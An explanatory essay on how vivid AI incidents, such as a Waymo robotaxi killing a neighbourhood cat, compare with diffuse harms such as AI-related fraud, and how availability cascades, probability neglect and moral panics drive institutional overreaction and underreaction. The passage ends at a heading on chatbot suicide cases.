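# How Vivid AI Incidents Lead Institutions to Overreact and Underreact

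## AI incidents and what a proportionate response would be

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Such events lead companies, regulators, legislatures and AI developers to change what they do, but the change may not be proportionate to the harm. Two cases from 2025 lie near opposite ends of the range.

In October 2025, a driverless taxi killed KitKat, a corner-shop cat known locally as the "Mayor of 16th Street", in San Francisco's Mission District. The taxi belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025), Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution urging California to let each county vote on robotaxis. State lawmakers had considered a similar bill in 2024 and withdrawn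 it. In a later broadcast, KQED described nationwide outrage and called KitKat the face of resistance to robotaxis, AI and the technology industry as a whole.

Over the same year, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it marked as AI-related. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses at $893,346,472, or about $40,000 a complaint, nearly twice the average for internet crime in general. The bureau had never counted this category before, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and it warned that the total may be too low. The total may also be too high, since a complaint that refers to AI does not prove that AI made the fraud succeed. Even with a generous discount, the losses are very large, but they are spread across thousands of complaints, with no single date, place or photograph to represent them.

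The cat had far more salience, which is how strongly an event attracts attention and stays in memory, regardless of its size. A financial loss can also be salient if the money disappears all at once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) begins its list of high-profile harms with a single scam that took $25.6 million. The FBI's total is about 35 times as large.

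### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A hazard is an existing condition that makes both near misses and incidents possible. Suppose a robotaxi has no sensor covering the ground beneath it. The blind spot is a hazard on every trip. If a child crawls under the car and a passer-by pulls her out in time, that is a near miss. If the car moves and injures her before anyone can reach her, that is an incident.

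Organisations define AI incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, requires actual harm for an incident: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes anything that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as an AI hazard. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, alongside what they call harm events, and use "hazard" for a flaw in the system itself. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

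Any count of AI incidents depends on whether the definition requires harm. Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that volunteers and researchers build mainly from news reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives its size as more than 1,200 incidents "of harm or near misses". Because some entries are near misses and others group several related events, this figure does not measure the number of harmful events. Hoffmann notes that the database holds more separate instances of harm than entries. Excluding near misses discards warnings that came without harm, but the narrow definition, which requires harm, is more useful for comparing a response with the damage that prompted it.

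Financial loss counts as harm to property under the OECD definition, so fraud qualifies. The definition also covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Under the definition, the FBI's 22,364 complaints could therefore count as much more serious than the death of a cat. Other harms fall outside the definition because they are not events. Hoffmann's examples include the effect on education of relying too much on AI.

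### Four kinds of institution

Companies that sell or use AI usually act first, because they need nobody's permission to withdraw a product or ban their staff from using a tool, and can do either within hours. AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, can act about as fast and with much wider effect, because a change to one model affects every product that other firms have built on it.

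Regulators work with the powers that existing law gives them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission issue the permits robotaxi companies need. Cities and counties have no say, which is why Fielder had to address a resolution to the state. Legislatures can create new powers, but they are slow, their laws are hard to undo, and a new law binds firms that had no part in the incident that prompted it.

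These institutions also bear different shares of the consequences. A regulator that lets a dangerous product stay on the road can expect public blame, but if it keeps a safe one off the road, the people who would have benefited will probably never know what they missed. A company that bans a useful tool loses the work the tool would have done, while its rivals lose nothing. So a response can make sense for the institution that chooses it and still do more harm than good overall. The standard that follows includes the gains and losses for everyone affected.

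### A standard of proportion

Expected harm is the product of three quantities:

expected harm = rate × exposure × severity

The rate is how often harm occurs per unit of use. Exposure is the amount of use, in miles, users or conversations. Severity is how bad each harm is. Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of probability and severity. Multiplying the probability of harm per mile by the number of miles driven gives the expected number of people hurt.

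The most familiar mistake is to count incidents without accounting for exposure, which for cars is the distance driven. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. A newspaper could describe all 64 accurately and still mislead its readers by leaving out that comparison. If the fleet drove twice as far at the same rate, the number of crashes would double even though the cars were no less safe.

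Severity is harder to measure than it looks because recorded losses often include only the costs that someone could invoice. The FBI records only $32 million in losses from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, but it says this figure normally excludes lost business, time, wages and equipment.

A response is worth making if the harm it prevents and the information it yields together outweigh the money the institution spends, the benefits people give up, and any harm from whatever they use instead. Suppose a county banned robotaxis and human drivers covered the same miles. At the rates above, there would be almost three additional crashes per million miles. The true figure would be lower because some passengers would take the bus, but the county would still need to count the additional crashes to judge whether the ban was worthwhile.

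An inquiry's findings are valuable as information only if they could change a later decision, however thorough the inquiry is. Pausing a taxi fleet for a week to inspect it can be worth the lost fares if the inspectors might find a fault that thousands of cars share. This is true even if the pause prevents no crashes that week.

This calculation leaves out the harm that has already happened. That harm is grounds for compensation and perhaps for punishment, but an incident matters for prevention only through what people can learn from it about future harm or about the remedies. Some measures prompted by an incident were therefore worth taking long before it. Such a measure can look like a panicked response to one event when the real failure was not taking it sooner.

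### Overreaction and underreaction

The political scientist Moshe Maor of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has done much to define policy overreaction and underreaction. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes "objective and/or perceived social costs" without offsetting objective or perceived benefits. *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (Maor, 2014) defines underreaction as a consistently slow or insufficient response by policymakers to a growing risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

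The word "perceived" is a problem because, as Maor acknowledges, it makes overreaction both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. Residents who dislike robotaxis may think a ban does little harm, while passengers who lose their rides think it does a great deal, and both perceptions would count. An objective definition is better for comparing cases. An overreaction is then a response whose harm and expense outweigh its benefits, judged by what could be known at the time. An underreaction is a missing, late or weak response when the benefits of a stronger one would have outweighed its harm and expense, judged in the same way. Public fear still counts because it affects people's lives, for example if frightened passengers go back to a more dangerous form of transport.

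This second definition is wider than the one in Maor's 2014 article, which covers risk that has increased but not constant risk. A harm can stay large and steady for years and still deserve a stronger response than it gets. Nobody can tell whether a harm has increased if it wasn't measured earlier, and the FBI did not measure AI-related fraud before 2025.

Maor's work suggests that an institution can respond disproportionately even when it has judged the risk correctly. The 2014 article distinguishes policymakers who underestimate a risk from those who estimate it accurately, and obstacles inside the organisation from obstacles outside it. Combining these distinctions gives four modes of underreaction, and in two of them policymakers estimate the risk accurately. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected executives sometimes overreact on purpose, to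 please voters or to signal an extreme position, and sometimes underreact on purpose, to avoid blame. A deliberate underreaction may later lead to a deliberate overreaction.

Maor adds that such policies can sometimes be effective. One reason, given in a footnote to the 2014 article, is that the people a policy is aimed at may mistake a proportionate response for a weak one, whereas an excessive response leaves no doubt that the government is serious. This is a fair point, but the cost-benefit standard already accounts for it. Whether a harsh penalty on one company made ten others fix a fault is a question of fact, but if it did, those ten repairs are benefits, and the penalty may not have been an overreaction.

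### Why hindsight is the wrong test

Both definitions refer to what could be known at the time, to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe it was more predictable than it was. After a disaster, people remember the warnings that came before it and forget the many similar warnings that came to nothing.

Outcomes can be badly misleading about whether a decision was right. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $500 million failure. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should buy the safeguard. But 99 times out of 100 there would have been no failure anyway, and a finance director could complain that the money was wasted. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $500,000 and, on these figures, the company is right to decline. If the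 failure then happens, an inquiry will find the memo rejecting the safeguard, and few people who read it will ask how likely the failure was.

Maor's LSE essay *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines* describes disproportion as a lack of fit between *expected* costs and benefits, so an institution can test for it before acting.

In this test, "what could be known" includes whatever officials could have found out at reasonable expense, as well as what they already knew. Adding a category to a complaint system costs little compared with losses of $893 million. An agency that never looked cannot use ignorance as an excuse, and its failure to look may itself be the underreaction.

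### How far one incident should move belief

If an incident matters through what it reveals, then the size of a reasonable response depends partly on how much a single event can reveal. Statisticians have a convenient tool for this, the gamma distribution, which can represent uncertainty about a rate. The belief behaves like an imaginary record of *a* deaths in *b* units of exposure, and the estimated rate is *a*/*b*. When *k* deaths then occur in *t* further units, the new estimate is

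(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

The formula assumes that deaths occur independently of one another and at a constant underlying rate.

Suppose the best estimate for each of two automated driving systems is 1 death per 100 million miles, fairly close to the rate for human drivers in the United States. Each system then kills someone within its next 3 million miles. This resembles what happened in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

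The first system is well measured. Its estimate was based on 100 deaths in 100 units (10 billion miles), and its new estimate is 101/100.03, or about 1.01 deaths per unit. The second system is novel, and its estimate was little more than an informed guess, given the same weight as data showing half a death in half a unit. Its new estimate is 1.5/0.53, or about 2.8 deaths per unit.

| | Well-measured system | Novel system |
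|---|---|---|
| Weight behind the first estimate | 100 deaths in 10 billion miles | 0.5 deaths in 50 million miles |
| Estimated deaths per 100 million miles, before | 1 | 1 |
| The same, after one death in 3 million miles | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| Probability that the true rate is above 1, before | 49% | 32% |
| The same, after | 53% | 79% |

Both columns describe the same death. For the well-measured system, it is a tragedy that leaves the estimated risk almost unchanged, and an authority that suspended the whole fleet because of the count alone would be overreacting. For the novel system, it nearly triples the estimated risk. If an investigation found a repair that halved the death rate, the repair would save about 1.4 lives per 100 million miles in the novel system and 0.5 in the well-measured one. A large change of mind after one death can therefore be rational, and the charge that regulators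 "panicked over a single crash" is mistaken when that crash made up much of the available evidence.

Even in the novel case, the raw figure is a poor guide to the risk. One death in 3 million miles is 33 per 100 million, but the updated estimate is far lower because 3 million miles is a very short record.

If the novel system drives another 97 million miles without a death, the estimate falls to 1.5/1.5, exactly where it began. This is a reason to prefer responses that expire or come up for review, such as a suspension with an end or review date. The news reports deaths but not uneventful miles, so a reader who relies on it adds to *k* and never to *t*, and can only become more alarmed.

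Systems also stop being novel. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes, by the company's estimate, than human drivers would have had over that distance. For an observer who began with the weak belief in the right-hand column, one more death at that point would raise their estimate by about 0.3, whereas a death after only 3 million miles raised it by 1.9.

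The example leaves out software changes and the cause of the death, both of which matter a good deal for AI. A developer can replace the system overnight, and the old version's record is then weaker evidence about the new one, so an AI product may belong nearer the right-hand column than its mileage suggests. When investigators look into the cause of the death, they may find a fault that every car in the fleet shares, which would justify a stronger response than the count does, or a coincidence that is unlikely to recur. How much weight to give the first estimate is also a judgement, and a company and its critics will rarely agree on it.

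### Wrong target, right size

A proportionate response must address the right problem as well as be the right size. Suppose a bank loses $10 million a year to callers who imitate customers with cloned voices, and $100,000 a year to mistakes by its customer-service chatbot. One of the chatbot's mistakes is ridiculed nationwide, and the bank spends $1 million on making the chatbot safer. The amount is reasonable given the bank's total losses, but the bank has overreacted to the chatbot's mistakes and underreacted to the voice fraud. Spending the money on the chatbot can save at most $100,000 a year, while the same money would pay for itself within a year if it cut the voice fraud by a tenth.

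Hoffmann's study suggests that such mismatches happen easily. Hoffmann sorts the cases in the AIID by how the harm came about and finds six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of the people overseeing it, and "integration harm", which arises when a system works as intended in a setting where its use does damage. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better security, for example, helps against misuse and attacks but not against integration harm. Hoffmann also finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, although many policies use capability, or the computing power behind it, to decide which systems to regulate. If a simple single-purpose program causes an incident and the resulting law covers only the largest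 models, the law will be too strict for some firms and won't apply to the firm whose program caused the incident.

The KitKat case is similar. Fielder's proposal concerned who should decide whether robotaxis operate at all. Critics of the 2024 bill had warned of a patchwork of local rules. In Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025), the self-driving-car consultant Brad Templeton objected to county-by-county rules; Fielder answered that California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. Mike Zeidan, who owned the shop and looked after the cat, told KQED that he would vote for more sensors underneath the car: "That could have been a child in front." If a blind spot caused the death, a county vote would be a very large response that left the blind spot in every car still driving elsewhere, while adding sensors would be a small response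 aimed at the hazard. But Fielder's resolution was also about corporate power and public transport, which sensors would not address.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what response is proportionate, because they weigh the two possible errors differently. Let *F* be the harm from restricting a system that was safe enough, and *M* the harm from leaving a dangerous one alone. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks the errors are equally bad will restrict the system when *p* is above 50 percent. Someone who thinks a missed danger is ten times worse will restrict it above about 9 percent, while someone who thinks losing a useful technology is nine times worse will wait for 90 percent. The precautionary principle, under which even a small risk of catastrophe is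 enough to require a serious response, puts the threshold lower than any of these.

If "dangerous" means a true rate above 1, the death raised the probability that the novel driving system is dangerous from 32 to 79 percent. Under these thresholds, that increase leads the first observer to support restrictions. The second wanted restrictions before anybody died and sees the whole episode as an underreaction, while the third still opposes them and sees any suspension as an overreaction. More miles and better investigations will narrow a dispute about *p* but not one about *F* and *M*, and people arguing about an incident seldom say which dispute they are having.

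## Availability cascades and the spread of beliefs about risk

Few people with a view on whether robotaxis or chatbots are dangerous have measured the danger themselves. They rely on the examples they remember and on what other people say. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how these two influences combine, using pesticides, waste dumps and an air crash as examples.

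Their theory starts with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works fairly well when common things are also the memorable ones. But news coverage over-represents unusual deaths, and people overestimate the toll of accidents and electrocution while underestimating that of heart disease, strokes and asthma. Memories also fade. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then steadily declines.

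Individual misjudgements often do not cancel out, because people take their judgements from one another. In an availability cascade, a belief about a risk becomes more plausible because more and more people express it. Each time someone does, others find the belief easier to recall and harder to contradict. Some people join in because they have learned something, or think they have, and some because they want others' approval.

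Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who promote an example to start a cascade. These people may be activists, politicians, journalists or executives. Kuran and Sunstein think many of them, perhaps most, believe what they say, so the term is not an insult.

### The Alar scare

Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1 percent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year safety study. Rats and mice exposed to moderate amounts of Alar had developed no extra tumours, but rodents exposed to high levels of UDMH had. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used these interim results to calculate that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, about one in 4,200 of those exposed.

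The NRDC planned its publicity so that consumers would hear the message from many outlets within a short time. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple overlaid with a skull and crossbones. Newspapers and talk shows took up the story, the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group, and shops and schools removed apples. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand had collapsed. Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. Before the end of the year, Uniroyal agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States.

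The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. But David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the science behind the scare was solid, a view that Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote.

The figures are more open to argument than Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests. At a risk of one in 250,000, the children in the NRDC's calculation would still have suffered roughly 80 to 100 cancers. Growers soon found substitutes for Alar, so withdrawing it may have been proportionate, provided the substitutes were safer, which nobody had established. Giving up apples was much harder to justify, because children who eat less fruit may be less healthy. The EPA had already announced its lower estimate when Uniroyal withdrew Alar, so anyone deciding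 at that point could have known, without hindsight, that the original estimate was probably far too high.

### Learning from what others say

In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. This can spread a false belief even when everyone involved reasons sensibly.

Suppose hospital managers announce, one after another, whether they think an AI note-taking tool is dangerous. Before any tests, the tool is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each manager has privately run a small test that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the test results, and if the evidence is tied, they go with their own test.

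Ana speaks first and reports what her test found. If Ben's test gives the same result, he repeats her verdict. If it gives the opposite result, the two cancel out and he goes with his own. Either way, the others can infer his result from his verdict. Now suppose Ana and Ben have both said "dangerous" and Chloe's test result is "safe". She has two results against one, so she sensibly says "dangerous". She would have said the same if her test had agreed with theirs, so the next manager learns nothing about her result from her verdict. He is in the same position she was in, so he also says "dangerous" whatever his test finds, and so does everyone after him.

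Ana and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, and the next two managers start afresh. The share of sequences that settle on the wrong view is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

On average, the cascade begins after fewer than four managers have spoken, and a hundred more verdicts add no information. If 101 managers had pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 50,000 times. Chloe is still right to copy, because a manager who relies on a single test is wrong 30 percent of the time. But when she copies, the managers after her don't learn her test result.

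Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced such cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Participants each drew a ball in private from one of two urns, then took turns announcing which urn they thought was being used. A single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of 56 rounds.

A consensus of this kind should be fragile because it is based on so little evidence. If someone published one more test showing the tool to be safe, even one no better than the managers' own, the lead for "dangerous" would shrink from two results to one. The next manager to get a "safe" result would then report that the tool is safe.

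### Hiding doubts

Real consensus is often more durable than that, which Kuran and Sunstein attribute to reputation. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they believe. Suppose that one in five managers who would otherwise say "safe" says "dangerous" instead, for fear of seeming careless about patients, and that listeners take every verdict at face value. If the tool is safe, the chance that a manager says "dangerous" is then 44 percent instead of 30 percent, until one view leads by two verdicts.

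| How often the wrong view is first to lead by two | No pressure | One in five hides a "safe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is safe, but "dangerous" gets ahead | 16% | 38% |
| The tool is dangerous, but "safe" gets ahead | 16% | 9% |

False alarms more than double, while missed dangers fall by about two-fifths. If the danger is initially as likely to be real as not, this change is worthwhile only for people who think a missed danger is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm. In a company where raising the alarm looks disloyal, people are under pressure to stay quiet instead, and the two rows of the table swap.

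Events at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, suggest why contrary evidence may fail to break a cascade. The houses stood near more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. From 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised her neighbours and kept the story in the news, once by planning to take coffins to the state capitol. In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects.

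The panel's finding changed almost nothing, though a similar finding in the hospital example would have reopened the question. People who doubted the danger risked being accused of helping a cover-up, and residents had called the governor a murderer to his face. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress set up the Superfund programme to clean up waste sites, at a cost of $1.6 billion over five years.

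Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved that the site ever posed a significant risk, but this lack of proof doesn't show that it was safe. For the science, they rely heavily on two sceptical works, Aaron Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* and a catalogue of "unfounded health scares" from the American Council on Science and Health. Their account of how the alarm spread is better supported than their verdict on the chemicals.

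Silence also changes what people believe. As some doubters stop speaking, the others hear fewer doubts and find it harder to hold on to their own. A single open dissenter can make a large difference. In Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines, when everyone else in the group gave the same plainly wrong answer, participants went along about a third of the time. They made far fewer errors when one other member disagreed with the group.

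### Probability neglect

The availability heuristic affects how likely people think a harm is, but even people who judge the likelihood correctly may give it too little weight. Sunstein calls this tendency "probability neglect." People concentrate instead on how bad the outcome would be, especially when it arouses strong emotion.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. When the experiment carried a risk of losing $20, the median answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance and $18 for a 99 percent chance. When the risk was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the probability made far less difference.

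People have trouble with small probabilities even without much emotion. In a survey study of road injuries that Sunstein cites, people said they would pay only 20 percent more to cut their risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the benefit was three times as large. Sunstein expects markets to correct some of the error, because a minority of careful buyers can move prices.

People who neglect probability judge expected harm almost entirely by its severity. This can produce panic, but it can equally produce complacency when a risk looks too small to bother with. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. But two trips a day for 55 years come to about 40,000 trips, and the chance of dying on one of them is about 1 percent. A rare fault in a chatbot presents the same difficulty,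 because the company cannot ignore the risk across hundreds of millions of users, even if each user reasonably can.

According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, companies and governments, like individuals, take excessive precautions against unlikely harms, partly because they have to answer to people who neglect probability.

### What people infer from one AI failure

One AI failure can change what people expect of unrelated systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Transference*, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32 after a recalculation. Some read that an algorithm had done the calculation and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm,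 or another person, would make wrong calculations in Kentucky. Other studies used different stories.

| Participants and subject of the story | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people representative of the US population, social security | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 people with technical training or jobs, fraud checks | 5.30 | 4.78 |
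| 502 online workers, unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The gap is roughly half a point, and people with a technical background showed it too. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In the study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for the gap. Scores on a 16-question quiz about AI did not affect the gap. In another study, the gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms varied.

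None of the four studies in the table included a group that read about no failure, so some of the gap may reflect a lower opinion of algorithms that participants already held. In the fourth study, the researchers gave everyone the same background error rate, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Generalising from a fault in one AI system to others is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. This argument is weaker for products built on the same AI lab's model, because a fault in one is good evidence about the rest.

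Earlier research on "algorithm aversion" looked at trust in the system that had failed. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known study in 2015. As Longoni and colleagues summarise this research, people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they didn't know how either had performed, but after seeing an error they lost faith in the algorithm faster than in the human. Later work found an exception for algorithms that can learn. However, people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. An AI failure may therefore make the public more pessimistic about AI without making it especially angry.

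The kind of mistake an AI makes also affects how people judge it. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) describes experiments which found that people assume AI struggles with the same things they do. They read too much into its failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. A chatbot that cannot count the letters in a word seems worse than it is, and one that passes a medical exam may seem safer.

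These experiments concern what people infer from a failure, not how their beliefs spread. But cascades depend heavily on how accurate people's first impressions are. If a bias reduced the accuracy of the hospital managers' tests from 70 to 60 percent, the share of cascades that settled on the wrong view would rise from 16 to 31 percent.

### How well the theory holds up

Kuran and Sunstein rely mainly on case histories, and they say in a footnote that they chose their three main cases because these illustrate the theory nicely. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often a striking event starts a cascade, or how often such cascades end in error.

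The theory is also compatible with almost any outcome. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the same facts can sustain alarm in one country and calm in another, as with nuclear power in the United States and France. They concede that heavy coverage of AIDS in the 1980s left much risky behaviour unchanged, and that they cannot always explain why cases differ. So the theory is better at explaining a scare afterwards than at predicting which incident will cause the next one.

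Availability cascades can be beneficial. When complaining about second-hand smoke seemed petty, people who minded it kept quiet, and nobody could change that alone. A campaign that made complaining respectable could leave most people better off. Kuran and Sunstein say that availability entrepreneurs sometimes perform "vital social services" in this way.

A cascade can also spread unconcern. If people who warn of a hazard look like cranks, they stop warning, others take their silence as reassurance, and the hazard seems even smaller. Kuran and Sunstein give this possibility much less space than mass scares, although they think such unconcern can cause many premature deaths. Some hazards are never publicly debated. Sunstein observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that heat waves receive little public attention, while air travel causes a great deal of worry.

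### Mistakes and values

Some critics object to treating public fear as a mistake. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticised Sunstein's wish to give experts more authority over risk. They favour a cultural explanation, in which people's fears reflect their values and their idea of a good society. If they are right, an official who tries to correct a fear may be overruling the public's values.

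Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this, agreeing that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether a risk is voluntary, whether it is fairly shared, and whether it threatens children. For example, a city could properly give more weight to the safety of pedestrians than to that of robotaxi passengers, because the passengers chose to ride.

They reply that such judgements deserve weight if people still hold them once they know the facts. A parent who fears Alar when told the risk is one in 4,200, but would not worry at one in 250,000, has been misled about the size of the risk. Sunstein adds that people who consider how bad an outcome is but ignore how likely it is think less clearly than experts.

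This reply is convincing for disputes about probability, but experts have no special authority over how to weigh a missed danger against a lost benefit. Two San Franciscans at a public meeting might both demand a vote on robotaxis for different reasons. One believes robotaxis crash more often than human drivers, and is probably wrong. The other dislikes corporate control of the streets and has made no error about crash rates.

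Fear harms people even when it is mistaken, and *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) concludes that governments should reduce it if the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. This reasoning could justify a visible safety check that prevents few accidents, though a clear explanation of the risk may be cheaper.

### Telling a cascade from independent agreement

When many people agree that an AI system is dangerous, they may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately. Kuran and Sunstein use the word "cascade" only for the first case. If an event leads millions of people to independently recognise a serious risk at once, their reaction is not a cascade, however strong it is.

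Timing can help distinguish a cascade from independent judgment. Independent observers of the same event should change their minds at about the same time, whereas a cascade spreads from the easily persuaded to the sceptical as the number of believers grows. Anonymous surveys can reveal reputational pressure, because people who hide their doubts in public may admit them in private. Tracing claims back to their origin also helps. Most of the coverage of Alar went back to one group's extrapolation from one unfinished study, so the number of reports was a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

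None of this shows whether the belief is true. In the hospital example without social pressure, 84 percent of cascades end in the correct view. People who judge independently can also all be wrong if they have seen the same unrepresentative news or share a bias about machines.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and 10,000 people post about it. If they are all sharing the same screenshot, the posts amount to one observation. If each of them asked the chatbot the question and got the same bad answer, the posts are strong evidence of a fault. They still do not show how often the fault occurs, because people who got a sensible answer have little reason to post.

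## Moral panic theory and the chatbot suicide cases

The theory of availability cascades explains how a belief about a risk spreads, but has less to do with blame. Sociologists study blame as part of moral panic, a surge of disproportionate public alarm about a person, group or thing seen as a threat to society. Chatbots and teenage suicide are a hard case for this idea, because the deaths are real and nobody knows how many a chatbot helped to cause.

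### Folk devils

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out moral panic theory in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Over a cold Easter weekend in 1964, bored young people in the English seaside town of Clacton scuffled, broke windows and damaged beach huts. Some were Mods, who rode scooters, and some were Rockers, who rode motorcycles. National newspapers described a day of terror, but Cohen put the damage at about £500.

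Reporters exaggerated the violence and predicted more of it, and scooters and certain clothes became symbols of menace. Police and residents then noticed minor trouble they would once have ignored, which seemed to confirm the predictions. Campaigners, whom sociologists call moral entrepreneurs, demanded action, and courts handed down harsher sentences. These campaigners resemble Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs. Mods and Rockers had become "folk devils", people whom society treats as embodying a problem. The crackdown could also make things worse by drawing crowds and hardening the two groups' identities.

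In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this account into five criteria. A moral panic requires heightened concern, hostility towards whoever is held responsible, and substantial consensus that the threat is serious. The reaction must also be disproportionate, and it must be volatile, meaning that it erupts suddenly and may subside as fast.

### Technology panics and amplified risks

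Adults often worry about how new technologies affect young people. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, begins with a 1941 study that judged more than half of a group of children to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular and people worry about it. Politicians respond to the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theories or methods carried over from the last technology. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and by then the public is worrying about something newer. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychology could become "an accomplice to a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

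Worries about new technology often fade as it becomes familiar. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* recalls Socrates' complaint that writing would make the young forgetful, which hardly anyone repeats now. But a worry can fade because it was unfounded, because engineers fixed the problem, or because people got used to the damage, so past panics are weak evidence about whether chatbots are harmful.

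Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory in 1988, the social amplification of risk framework. It treats news outlets, scientists, agencies and campaign groups as "amplification stations", which receive information about a risk and strengthen or weaken it before passing it on. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* gives the example of genetically modified food, where media attention led people to see greater risks and smaller benefits. When coverage declined, the perceived risks appeared to fall back, but the perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year.

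The framework covers dampening as well as alarm, so it is less one-sided than moral panic theory, but it is also harder to refute. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that critics consider it untestable and useful only in hindsight, while others reply that a framework can organise evidence without making predictions.

### Two deaths and the responses to them

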